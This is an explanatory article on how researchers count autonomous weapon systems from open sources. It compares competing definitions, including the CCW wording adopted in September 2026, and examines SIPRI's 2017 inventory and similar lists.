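# Measuring the spread of autonomous weapons from open sources

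## What an open-source count of autonomous weapons counts

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty on weapons that may injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, but still dispute the definition's exact wording. Researchers outside government try to work out which countries develop, own or use these weapons. Armed forces keep much of this secret, so the researchers rely on open sources (material anyone can lawfully obtain), such as company brochures, government statements, contract notices, patents, satellite images and photographs of wreckage.

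Three institutions supply much of the evidence. The independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists weapon systems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, counts contract documents issued by China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) collects what states say about their own policies.

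Open sources vary in quality and in how long they stay available. For SIPRI's dataset, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) used industry guides, newspaper articles, scientific papers and even YouTube videos. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) used more than 9,000 Chinese notices that have since disappeared from the web. It does not cite individual documents, partly because their contents are sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work.

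### How a machine senses, decides and acts

Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that autonomy in any physical machine comes from combining three capabilities, sensing, deciding and acting. A robot vacuum cleaner has all three. When a sensor detects a chair leg, the control program applies a rule, such as turning left or right at random, and motors turn the wheels. A better model also stores a map of the floor, so the program can keep track of places the sensors do not currently reach. A person switches the cleaner on and chooses the room, but nobody steers it round the chair.

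Some weapons follow the same sequence with different parts. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. In some loitering munitions, a camera or antenna collects data, software compares the data with stored patterns, such as the signal of an air defence radar, and the control system puts the drone into a dive when it finds a match. People set the search area, waiting time and target category in advance. With other loitering munitions, an operator watches the camera picture and picks the target.

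A weapon with complex software does not necessarily pick its own target. A landmine follows a single rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it lies between two limits. The Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, has a far more complex control system that compares possible routes and finds the quickest and most economical one, but it flies towards a predetermined target. A researcher who ranked the two by sophistication would put the missile first, even though only the mine attacks something that no person selected.

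SIPRI's researchers therefore take a functional approach, recording which tasks a system performs by itself rather than labelling the whole system autonomous or not. An earlier SIPRI working paper, *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016), sorted these tasks into five areas: moving about, maintaining the machine (such as refuelling or finding faults), working with other machines or people, gathering battlefield intelligence, and using force. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls selecting and attacking targets "critical functions". A drone that takes off, navigates and lands unaided but fires only when an operator presses a button has a great deal of autonomy, but none in the critical functions.

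Movement is the most common use of autonomy in the military systems that Boulanin and Verbruggen examined, so a long list of "autonomous military systems" may contain few autonomous weapons. The division of tasks between human and machine can also change during a mission, when an operator takes over a function or hands it back. And because autonomy depends mainly on software, two weapons can look identical from the outside but differ in the function that a researcher wants to record. Boulanin and Verbruggen call autonomy a "diffuse" technology that is hard to track or measure.

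### Five units of counting

Researchers who agree on every weapon's functions could still publish different totals, because they might count different things: types of weapon, national programmes, countries that own the weapons, units produced, or uses in combat. A programme here means an organised national effort to develop, buy or field a system, whether or not it succeeds.

Suppose an imaginary country, Arland, has four autonomous weapons programmes. The first produced a loitering munition that can pick its own targets, with a short-range and a long-range version both in service. The second, a robotic sentry gun for the border, is still in trials. The defence ministry cancelled the third, an armed ground vehicle, after two years. In the fourth, the navy bought 12 foreign-made guns that fire by themselves at incoming missiles. Arland has built 900 loitering munitions, all for its own army,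 which launched 40 of them in a border clash. Operators picked the target on a screen in 37 cases, and the munition's software picked it in the other three.

| What the researcher counts | Arland's figure | How another counting rule would treat Arland |
|---|---|---|
| Types of weapon in service | 2 | 3, if the two versions of the munition count separately |
| National programmes | 4 | 3, if the cancelled vehicle drops out |
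| Countries that own such weapons | 1 | Still 1, however many weapons Arland buys |
| Units produced | 900 | 872, if the researcher counts weapons in stock after the clash, imports included |
| Uses in combat | 3 | 40, if every launch counts |

A newspaper could correctly report any of these figures as the extent of Arland's autonomous weapons, as long as it named the unit. The figure in one row cannot be converted into the figure in another, because four programmes might yield 900 weapons, nine, or none. Likewise, an entry in SIPRI's dataset does not imply that anybody owns the weapon, because the dataset includes cancelled systems as well as finished ones.

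Contract documents are a further step removed, since they record programmes and purchases. A programme may generate dozens of notices, and a single notice may cover several tasks. Probasco and colleagues did not break down their total by technique or military task because they thought the result could mislead. Some of their documents had too little detail to classify, and others involved several techniques or tasks at once.

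### Spread to new countries and growth within one

Proliferation means the spread of a weapon to more holders, or an increase in the number one holder has. If Arland, the only country with loitering munitions, sells 50 to a neighbour, the number of owning countries rises from one to two. If Arland's army orders another 5,000 for itself, the number of owners stays the same, although the order may alarm the neighbour much more than the sale would alarm anyone else. A map of owners does not show this order, and a production total includes it but does not show where the weapons went.

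Both processes are under way among missiles and armed drones in general, though most of these weapons would need separate checking before anyone called them autonomous. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter summary from its 2026 yearbook, reports that manufacturers are producing and exporting them at much higher rates than before, because of current wars and because states want to replenish or expand their arsenals. Exports can create new owners and expansion enlarges one owner's arsenal, but replenishment does neither. If Arland replaces the 40 munitions it fired, the factory's output goes up while the army's stock returns to its old level, so wartime production figures can overstate how fast arsenals are growing.

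### Who wants the numbers

Diplomats at the CCW have the most immediate use for these counts. A group of government experts there has a mandate for 2024–26 to formulate elements of a possible agreement. In the 2026 SIPRI yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, trace the group's disputes over wording to a practical interest in which types of weapon a future agreement would leave out. Diplomats weighing a draft definition need to know which existing weapons it would cover and who owns them, so a list of types with their owners is more useful to them than any total.

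Defence planners usually care about particular rivals. Probasco and colleagues, writing for planners and policymakers in the United States, recommend sustained monitoring of Chinese open sources to follow new capabilities, notice shifts in priorities and catch early signs of deployment. Such readers are more interested in what China is buying, and how soon it could field it, than in how many countries have autonomous weapons.

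Campaigners both use and produce this kind of data. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations and academic partners, seeks a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. According to its *Research and monitoring*, its research team tracks which states support a treaty and which weapon systems exist or have been announced as in development. The coalition has an obvious interest in showing that the problem is growing, but its *Frequently asked questions* draws the boundary fairly tightly. It excludes software that only recommends targets, such as Israel's Lavender system, and aiming devices that lock a rifle on to a target but leave the decision to fire to a person, although including them would raise the count.

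Forecasters need more from a count than its other users do. To project how many countries will have autonomous weapons in ten years, they need the same quantity measured in the same way at several dates. If the team compiling a later list searched more countries or used a looser definition, forecasters could not tell how much of the rise was real and how much came from the change in method.

### No running count of programmes

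None of the three institutions publishes a running count of national autonomous weapons programmes. SIPRI's dataset described 381 military systems as of April 2017, many of them unarmed. In the same study, SIPRI mapped military research projects in the ten largest arms-producing countries and China. That mapping is closer to a list of programmes, but it covered only projects that were active or recently completed at the time. SIPRI mapped ownership separately for air defence systems, sentry guns, loitering munitions and systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. Adding up the countries on these four maps would count some of them several times.

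CSET's documents cover one country and two years. CSET has studied requests for proposal, in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites bids, and award notices, which name the supplier that won a contract. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 award notices. It counts "AI-related" transactions, a category much wider than weapons that includes autonomous vehicles, logistics systems and virtual reality.

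UNIDIR's AI Policy Portal has the broadest geographical coverage. It profiles the AI policies of all 193 UN member states, according to UNIDIR's *Policy portals*. UNIDIR's factsheet *Artificial Intelligence Policy Portal* (2024) explains that the information comes from official open sources and material that states choose to submit, and that the purpose is to promote transparency and confidence between states. The portal records strategies, responsible agencies and cooperation, so the amount of detail in a state's profile does not show whether that state has or is developing autonomous weapons.

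The Weapons Monitor from Stop Killer Robots does not provide a current worldwide count of national programmes either, since the campaign presents it as a set of examples. Anyone who quotes such a count has therefore probably combined several of these sources, and should be able to explain which unit they used and how they avoided counting the same effort twice.

### Indicators, frames and errors

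Outsiders can seldom inspect a weapon's software or read a secret budget, so they work from indicators, which are observable things, such as contracts or patents, that researchers use as signs of something hidden. How much an indicator proves depends on the question. A PLA request for software that recognises ships in satellite images is decent evidence that some part of the PLA wants that ability, weaker evidence of an organised weapons programme, and very weak evidence that a weapon is in service. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among their documents, and many of the sums were small enough to suggest experiments.

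A study can count only what falls within its sampling frame, the set of countries, firms or documents it searches. SIPRI's dataset concentrated on 12 large arms producers, including the United States, China, Russia, Israel and South Korea. Turkey and Iran were not on the list, so a weapon that only those two had developed and fielded fell outside the search. Boulanin and Verbruggen also left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, mainly because mapping them would have required a separate study. They state that the dataset is not comprehensive. If someone later turns such a list into a world map, a country that nobody searched can look the same as one where a search found nothing.

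Within the frame, a researcher can wrongly count a case or wrongly leave one out. A false positive is a counted case that does not meet the definition. For example, a brochure may advertise an "autonomous" armed drone when the word refers only to navigation. Most weapons with automatic target recognition still need an operator to approve each attack, according to Stop Killer Robots, and it is difficult to verify how much autonomy a system has over which function. A researcher who took target recognition as proof that a weapon is autonomous would count many of these weapons by mistake.

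A false negative is a real case that the count misses. The maker of a loitering munition may never mention that the software can attack without approval, or the contract may be secret. McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified documents and write that their analysis "almost certainly underestimates" what the Chinese defence sector buys in this field.

The two errors can also cancel out in the total. Suppose 20 countries own autonomous weapons and a researcher lists 20, but five of those listed have no such weapons and five real owners are missing. The total is right, but a diplomat who used the list to decide which governments to approach would still get ten countries wrong.

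## How the definition changes the number

Whether an entry on a list of autonomous weapons is a false positive depends on how the list defines them. Governments, campaigners and diplomats have written at least six definitions for different purposes, and a weapon can easily meet one but not another.

### Six wordings

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The current definition, quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator", but removing "human" didn't affect which weapons count, because the directive defines an operator as a person. The directive classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they are intended to engage only targets or target groups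 that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) includes in this category some "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the launcher once fired.

Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, proposed a different scheme in 2012, based on a person's role in the decision to attack. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only on command. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while somebody watches and can stop it, and with a human out of the loop, it attacks without human input. Human Rights Watch called out-of-the-loop weapons fully autonomous, along with those whose supervisor had too little chance to intervene for it to matter. More recently it has framed its demands around "meaningful human control", and wants a ban on systems that inherently operate without it.

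British military doctrine defined autonomy much more narrowly in 2017. An autonomous system had to be able to understand "higher-level intent" and choose its own course of action to achieve what its commander wanted. Sari reports that a year later the United Kingdom told other states that the Phalanx, a radar-guided ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, could detect targets from parameters its controller had set but could not both detect and select them by its own reasoning. Britain's position has since changed. The test in its 2022 policy on military AI was whether people are involved in a way that suits the context. In 2023, Britain joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons.

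The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began in 2014 with four critical functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. In 2015 it used "select" to cover searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets. Its present definition covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

China's list is the narrowest. In a 2018 paper to the CCW, it named five features: the weapon is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China used the same five features to describe "unacceptable" weapons and allowed for an acceptable class that stays under human control. The list describes what China would ban, so researchers who use it to define all autonomous weapons are applying it too broadly.

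### The wording of September 2026

The newest text is in the report that the CCW's group of government experts adopted on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) describes the outcome as an agreement among the treaty's 128 states parties. Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with "loss of life" as the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

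Small changes in wording during the drafting of this text changed which weapons it covered. A draft of November 2024 covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, required all three functions, and each additional requirement can only shorten the list of weapons that qualify. The change also created a loophole, because a government could argue that an operator who tells a munition to look for enemy radars has done the identifying. An added subparagraph closed it by stating that a system still qualifies when a human sets the parameters of its targets. Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament meetings, lists the two changes together in its *CCW Report*.

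In March 2026 the group added an exclusion to the definition for systems used when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. Ireland called this a loophole, arguing that an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer and farther the weapon travels. Bangladesh wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", so that people would have to pick each target and not just the group, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 31 August debate.

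The difference between "specific group of targets" and "group of specific targets" affects whether some real designs count as autonomous. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an American missile designed to release six small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. People choose the group, and each munition's software then finds and attacks a vehicle by itself. The munitions would count as autonomous under Bangladesh's wording, "group of specific targets". They probably do not under "specific group of targets", the wording the group kept, because the chair gave a particular formation that personnel have identified as an example of what the exclusion covers.

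Shortly before the adoption, the chair also recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. The designers' intent and the weapon's main function are irrelevant, and the group had considered proposals based on each but did not adopt them, according to another automatic transcript from the United Nations. A test of main purpose might have excluded a gun built to shoot down missiles.

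Paragraph 25 remains a working characterisation. Türkiye put on record that it is descriptive and leaves future understandings open, and the treaty talks have got no further than a November decision to open a path towards an agreement (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four dated drafts of the wording from the nine months before adoption, so anyone who counts weapons by "the CCW definition" needs to give the date of the version they used.

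### Seven hard cases

The table applies each wording to weapons researchers regularly argue about. "Yes" means the weapon counts as autonomous, and a question mark means a careful researcher could defend the opposite answer. Patriot is an American air defence missile system whose automatic mode launches interceptors unless the crew intervenes. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that finds and attacks radars by itself.

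| Weapon | US directive | Human Rights Watch, 2012 | UK, 2017 | ICRC | China's five features | CCW, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No | Yes? | No | Yes? | No | No? |
| Phalanx ship gun | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes | No | Yes? |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Yes | Yes? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harpy loitering munition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fire-and-forget missile | No | No | No | No? | No | No? |
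| Drone that locks on for its last seconds after an operator picks the target | No | No | No | No? | No | No? |
| Targeting aid whose output a human approves | No | No? | No | No | No | No? |
| **Weapons counted (lowest to highest)** | **3** | **1 to 5** | **0** | **3 to 6** | **0** | **2 to 7** |

Twelve of the 42 answers are judgement calls, and three of those concern landmines. Nobody intervenes after a mine is laid, so on a literal reading the mine selects its victim. Sari disagrees, arguing that a mine reacts to pressure or proximity without comparing anything, and so selects nothing. The US directive exempts mines, and the CCW group has left them to an existing protocol of the treaty. Those decisions are about which rules should apply, not how a mine works. A mine arguably has four of the five features on China's list and fails only because it does not learn.

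Phalanx and Patriot are doubtful cases in the Human Rights Watch column because a supervisor with only a few seconds to react may not really be supervising. Phalanx is also doubtful in the CCW column, because it mostly fires at missiles with nobody aboard. The chair's reading favours "yes" because the gun can shoot down a crewed aircraft, but a government could fairly reply that the words "loss of life" must exclude some weapons. Patriot is the easier case because shooting down crewed aircraft is one of its intended uses.

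The missile and the drone show that two parts of paragraph 25 fit together poorly. The main sentence concerns what a system can do, but the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. A missile is outside the characterisation if a crew fires it at a tank they have chosen, but the same missile is probably inside if they fire it into an area where it may home in on any tank. Sari makes a similar point about homing missiles generally, which become more like the Harpy as the area and the range of acceptable targets widen. A researcher counting missiles in warehouses cannot apply this test because it depends on how each missile is launched.

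The drone presents the same difficulty over a smaller area. Its target lock continues the attack if jamming cuts the link to the operator. As long as the drone follows the vehicle the operator picked, the software is only steering. If the drone loses that vehicle behind a building and switches to the next one it sees, the software has selected a target. The ICRC's short wording does not expressly exclude targets that people choose in advance, so the researcher has to decide whether the operator's choice counts as the selection.

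### From almost none to most armed forces

None of the seven weapons counts under the British test of 2017 or China's five features, and a world total based on either would be at or near zero. The British figure could rise because software keeps getting better at acting on general instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also suggests the number is small. It describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that independently identify a target and destroy it without manual human control, and says they are "not yet in widespread development".

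If the US directive is read at face value, the total is much larger and the spread began decades ago. Phalanx entered service around 1980, and more than 20 countries besides the United States have adopted it, according to Sari. Counting that one gun raises the number of owning countries from about zero to more than 20, even before counting Patriot, the Harpy or their competitors. If a researcher also counts the doubtful cases, mines and homing missiles are included. Most armed forces hold one or the other, so the count is then of little use for tracking proliferation, because hardly any country with armed forces is left to add.

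Researchers who use the same wording can still reach counts at opposite ends of this range, because "select" has no settled meaning. In NATO doctrine, staff select a target by finding possible targets, studying them, checking the intelligence, confirming that an attack would be lawful, ranking the targets and then verifying that the one in the sights is the one on the list. Sari finds no deployed weapon that does all of this. The usual candidate is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that a UN panel linked to attacks on retreating forces in Libya in 2020, but the panel's account does not show that the munition carried out the earlier stages itself. A researcher who applied the American definition but took "select" in the full NATO sense would therefore count no deployed autonomous weapons.

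Most definitions only make sense on a more modest reading, in which people choose a category of target, such as enemy radars, and the machine finds and attacks members of it. Sari regards this as the typical autonomous weapon, and the CCW chair similarly explains that a system qualifies if it determines for itself which objects within a class to attack. Anyone publishing a count should state that they use this reading, because it affects the total more than the choice between most of the official texts does.

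### Where a targeting aid ends and a weapon begins

Much of the recent growth in military AI is in decision-support systems, software that analyses information and recommends action without applying force. Sari's examples include Project Maven, an American programme that finds and classifies objects in video and satellite images, and Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-checks intelligence to suggest targets. A person must make at least one decision before the output of such software leads to the use of force, whereas an autonomous weapon applies force itself. This distinction is convenient for a count because it excludes systems that could otherwise make up most of the total, and researchers can test it by asking whether a system can apply force without a further human decision.

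The distinction is not always clear, though. Sari notes that some automated tools narrow the operator's role to confirmation. If an officer approves every suggestion within seconds, a human is still formally making the decision. An outside researcher may learn from a brochure that approval is required, but will almost never learn how long it takes. Human Rights Watch's 2012 scheme could be read as treating such approval as meaningless, but the US directive could not, because the software is not a weapon system.

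Networks also complicate the definition. Earlier CCW drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which excluded equipment that only assists it, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The final text requires only that the parts operate together. The chair told delegates that the meaning was the same. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari doubts this, and points out that in a network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it, with the roles changing from hour to hour. Read literally, the new wording could cover a sensor or an analytical program simply because it could supply information for an autonomous attack. The targeting aid has a question mark in the last column because the same software would be part of an autonomous weapon if it were connected to a launcher with the approval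 step switched off.

### Recording functions instead of labels

The argument for SIPRI's functional approach goes roughly as follows:

1. Autonomy belongs to tasks and not to whole weapons.
2. Law and policy are concerned with some of those tasks and not others. Switzerland told the CCW group in 2018 that what matters is "the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously".
3. Governments disagree more about which tasks make a weapon autonomous than about what a given weapon does. American and British officials could agree on every step of a Phalanx's firing sequence and still have labelled the gun differently in 2018.
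4. Anyone with a record of tasks can apply whichever label they like afterwards. Nobody can work backwards from the label to the tasks.
5. Researchers should therefore record tasks first and apply definitions later.

The third premise needs some repair. Understanding a commander's intent and learning beyond expectations are qualities of a system, not tasks it performs, so a list of tasks cannot show whether a weapon meets the British or Chinese tests. Adding columns for whether people can stop the weapon and whether it learns after launch would fix most of this problem. Sari would base the definition mainly on how the operator and the system divide the work, since even in a Harpy people choose the category of target, and the machine does neither identification nor selection entirely by itself. To record that division, the "selects targets" column would have to be split into separate columns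 for who sets the category, who finds a candidate, who checks that it matches, and who chooses when several match.

Critics can fairly object that this method gives a minister who asks how many countries have autonomous weapons a spreadsheet instead of a total. There is no single total because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and a researcher who publishes one number has chosen a definition without showing readers that choice. The spreadsheet lets researchers calculate several totals, each with its counting rule stated, and other people can reproduce them. The drawback is that advocates will quote whichever total suits them.

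A more damaging objection is that a weapon's functions can change. If Arland, the imaginary country with 900 loitering munitions, installed an update that let all of them attack without approval, its count of autonomous weapons would rise from zero to 900 in an afternoon, and no photograph would show the change. Commanders can have the opposite effect by using rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force, to forbid a mode that the software still contains. Defenders of the functional approach can answer this objection by keeping separate, dated records of what the weapon can do, which modes the armed force permits, and what happened in known attacks.

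That answer is right in principle, but it requires evidence outsiders rarely have. Brochures may reveal the first record, but the second is usually in classified orders. Choosing between the records also revives the dispute over definitions. Under paragraph 25, classification depends on what a weapon can do, so a dormant automatic mode is enough. The American semi-autonomous category depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so a drone with that dormant mode could be semi-autonomous under the American definition and a lethal autonomous weapon under paragraph 25. The functional approach does not resolve this disagreement, but unlike a label alone, it shows exactly where the disagreement affects the count.

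### Do states define their own weapons away?

Critics often suspect governments of defining autonomous weapons to exclude the weapons they already have. Some of the evidence is consistent with this. Britain, whose navy uses Phalanx, said in 2018 that Phalanx does not select targets. China's list leaves out every weapon that anyone, including China, is known to have fielded. In a briefing reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the chair of the CCW group named the treatment of existing defensive systems among the most controversial questions in the talks.

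The United States is weak evidence against the suspicion. Its directive covers Phalanx and Patriot, both of which it built, but US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Washington therefore gave up little by including them, since only an internal review follows from the definition. Germany is better evidence. A German company makes MANTIS, a gun system that Sari groups with Phalanx, yet in August 2026, when the text might become the basis of a treaty, Germany argued that the characterisation should be broad rather than too narrow.

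Differences over law and engineering explain other choices at least as well. The United States wanted mines left out because a CCW protocol already regulates them. Panama resisted a stricter test of lethality, arguing that the word has no basis in the laws of war, which protect civilians from injury as well as death. Ireland's worry about targets that change while a weapon is in flight is technical and would apply to any country's missiles. The ICRC has no weapons to protect, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and opposed any reduction in its scope.

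These arguments do not rule out self-interest, because a government can hold a sound legal view that also suits its navy. Panama and Ireland lose little by favouring a broad text. Only cases in which a state's reasoning disadvantages its own weapons can separate legal conviction from self-interest, and there are few of them. The suspicion of self-interest is fairly well supported for particular exclusions, especially Britain's reading of Phalanx, but poorly supported as a general rule. A researcher who borrows a government's definition should therefore check how it treats that government's own weapons before using it to compare countries.

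## Inventories of weapon systems: SIPRI and the university lists

An inventory lists weapon systems in rows, with columns for properties such as who makes each system, who owns it and which tasks it performs by itself. This is the most direct way to apply the functional approach. The researcher Heather Roff built an inventory in 2016, and SIPRI published the best-known one in 2017. In 2023, two researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, and the University of Southern Denmark published a catalogue of loitering munitions. All three are now dated.

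### How SIPRI compiled its list

SIPRI's researchers first chose which countries to search, taking those whose firms had the biggest sales among the world's 100 largest arms companies in 2014: the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, France, Italy, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Germany, India and Sweden. They added China despite having no sales figures for it, because they believed at least nine of its ten big state-owned arms groups would have made the top 100.

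The researchers also included some systems from outside these 12 countries. The appendix lists a Swiss anti-aircraft gun, and South Africa appears among the makers of systems that protect vehicles. These entries make the list fuller, but they also make it harder to tell which systems the researchers searched for and which they happened to come across.

Next, the researchers decided to include any armed system that performed at least one of the listed functions by itself, even if that function was only navigation. They also included unarmed military robots, because an army could later fit them with weapons or targeting software. For each system, they recorded its type, purpose, maker, users, stage of development, and autonomous functions in five capability areas.

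They aimed to find at least three independent sources for each system. This was difficult for many systems because makers gave few details, some sources had a reason to mislead, and translations were uncertain. The dataset therefore uses a colour code to grade how reliable the information is. The printed appendix instead uses one asterisk for conflicting information and two for a lack of sources.

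A single claim can satisfy the three-source rule if a trade magazine and a newspaper both repeat a company's press release. The asterisks usually mark a whole row, so they don't show whether the doubt concerns the number of users or the ability to attack. Rows without an asterisk can also contain mistakes. One lists the LD2000, a short-range Chinese gun, with a tracking range of 3,000 kilometres, while similar guns in the same table are listed at between three and eight. Somebody probably entered metres in a column meant for kilometres.

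### From 381 systems to 49

In April 2017 the dataset held 381 systems, of which 175 were armed and 195 unarmed. The researchers could not tell whether the other 11 carried weapons. Development was complete for 225 systems and under way for 131, while 11 had been cancelled and 14 were of unknown status. More than half of the systems, 221, were aircraft.

| Capability area | Systems with at least one such function | Example |
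|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 | Following a route without a pilot |
| Targeting | 154 | Recognising a tank by its shape and height |
| Intelligence | 56 | Noticing an intruder at the edge of a base |
| Working with other machines or people | 55 | Flying in formation |
| Looking after the system itself | 42 | Detecting engine failure |

These figures add up to 584 because many systems have functions in several areas.

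The 154 systems in the targeting row are the ones people are most likely to mistake for autonomous weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen divide them into four groups. In 50 systems, the software finds or tracks targets but a person decides whether to attack. Another 49 can attack without a person's direct involvement. For 31, mostly air defence systems, they could not establish which of the two applied. The remaining 24 only pass on information about targets. Of these, 23 are unarmed and the status of one is unknown.

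Under the definition used here, the dataset contained between 49 and 80 autonomous weapons, depending on how the 31 unclear cases are classified. Even the higher figure is only about a fifth of the 381 systems in the dataset. Both figures are minimums for the number worldwide, since the researchers never claimed to have found every system.

The appendix lists 19 air defence systems, 17 vehicle protection systems, three sentry guns and nine loitering munitions under headings that refer to autonomous engagement, meaning the ability to attack without approval. It also lists Taranis, a British experimental combat drone, as having this ability. These add up to 49, the published figure, so they are very probably the systems it counts.

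Fourteen of the 49 had no users. Five of those were loitering munitions that the United States, Germany or Britain had cancelled, and others were prototypes or products that nobody had bought. The other 35 had at least one listed user, but fewer than 35 were in service. The appendix gives users for 12 vehicle protection systems, whereas Boulanin and Verbruggen count only seven in use. One of the 12, the Russian Afghanit, was still in development.

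### Sentry guns and loitering munitions

A single "yes" in a column can omit important details about how a weapon works. The dataset includes three sentry guns, which are gun turrets that use cameras to spot people. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, two of them, South Korea's SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech, reportedly could only alert an operator, who then took control and decided whether to fire. The appendix nevertheless lists both as capable of autonomous engagement.

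The third, the Super aEgis II from the South Korean company DODAAM, is a better fit. DODAAM designed it to carry out the whole sequence by itself, including a spoken warning to the person it had detected. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode that requires an operator to enter a password before the gun can fire. DODAAM said all its customers used this mode. A researcher following the appendix could therefore count three autonomous sentry guns. The count could fall to one if the researcher required a known ability to fire without an operator, and to none if the researcher required evidence that an owner had used that ability.

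Among loitering munitions, the researchers found only four operational models that could find, track and attack targets by themselves. Israeli companies made all four: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. The original Harpy worked only this way, while the other three also had a mode that kept an operator involved. When Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in April 2016, it reportedly chose that mode.

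SIPRI considered only munitions that could stay in the air for about half an hour or more. This cut-off made the job manageable, but it excluded the Switchblade, an American munition that soldiers can carry in a backpack and that can loiter for ten minutes. The Switchblade was a well-known example of the smaller weapons then spreading among infantry and special forces.

The decision to leave out guided munitions had a larger effect. Most would not have qualified as autonomous weapons, because people assign their targets before launch. But operators can instead give the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile, an area and a type of target, and it then searches there for armoured vehicles. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe it in the text and include it in a sample of guided munitions that they label "non-representative". So, for practical reasons, the main count omitted at least one operational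 weapon that selects its own targets, and nobody knows how many others a full search would have found.

### Why 89 countries had air defences and ten had vehicle protection

SIPRI found automatic air defence systems, such as Phalanx and Patriot, in at least 89 countries. Active protection systems defend tanks and other armoured vehicles by detecting incoming rockets and firing at them. SIPRI found only ten countries that had developed or acquired vehicles with these systems.

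Sales explain the difference better than age does, since the Soviet Drozd vehicle protection system dates from 1978, two years before Phalanx. The appendix lists 35 users for the Swiss-made Skyguard, 22 for Phalanx and 19 for the Russian AK-630 gun, but no more than about five for any vehicle protection system. A ship or an air base also has more room for a safety zone than a tank with infantry walking beside it. The US military had pioneered vehicle protection systems but had never formally acquired or fielded them, partly because many fire explosives that could hurt civilians or friendly troops.

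The two totals also measure different degrees of autonomy. The map behind the figure of 89 covers "automatic" and "semi-automatic" systems, and many air defences have a mode in which an operator must approve every launch. Vehicle protection systems have no time to wait for approval, so all 17 models in the dataset detect, select and attack without it. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away. The figure of ten includes the United States, though, so it isn't an exact count of armies with working systems either.

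Nor does the figure of 89 count programmes. It counts each owner once, and 63 of the 89 countries had more than one type of system. Even if each of those 63 had only two types, there would be 152 pairings of a country with a system:

(89 − 63) × 1 + 63 × 2 = 152

Each pairing might reflect a separate effort to develop or buy a system. But a government that spent ten years on a design and then abandoned it adds nothing to the 89. Some of the purchases were also very old. The oldest model still in use, the Soviet S-75, dates from 1957.

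The appendix gives the number of users for each of 19 air defence systems. These numbers add up to 156, but fewer than 156 countries own the systems, because many countries are counted several times. The appendix doesn't name the users, so nobody can remove the duplicates from the printed table alone.

### Roff's list of deployed weapons

Roff complained that in the first years of the CCW talks, participants usually mentioned only two or three existing weapons that seemed to be autonomous, such as the Harpy. When the ICRC asked for more data, Roff responded by searching public sources for weapons that the five largest arms exporters (Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany) had already deployed and that their own leading companies had made. *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016) reports that the search produced 284 systems, coded on about 20 variables.

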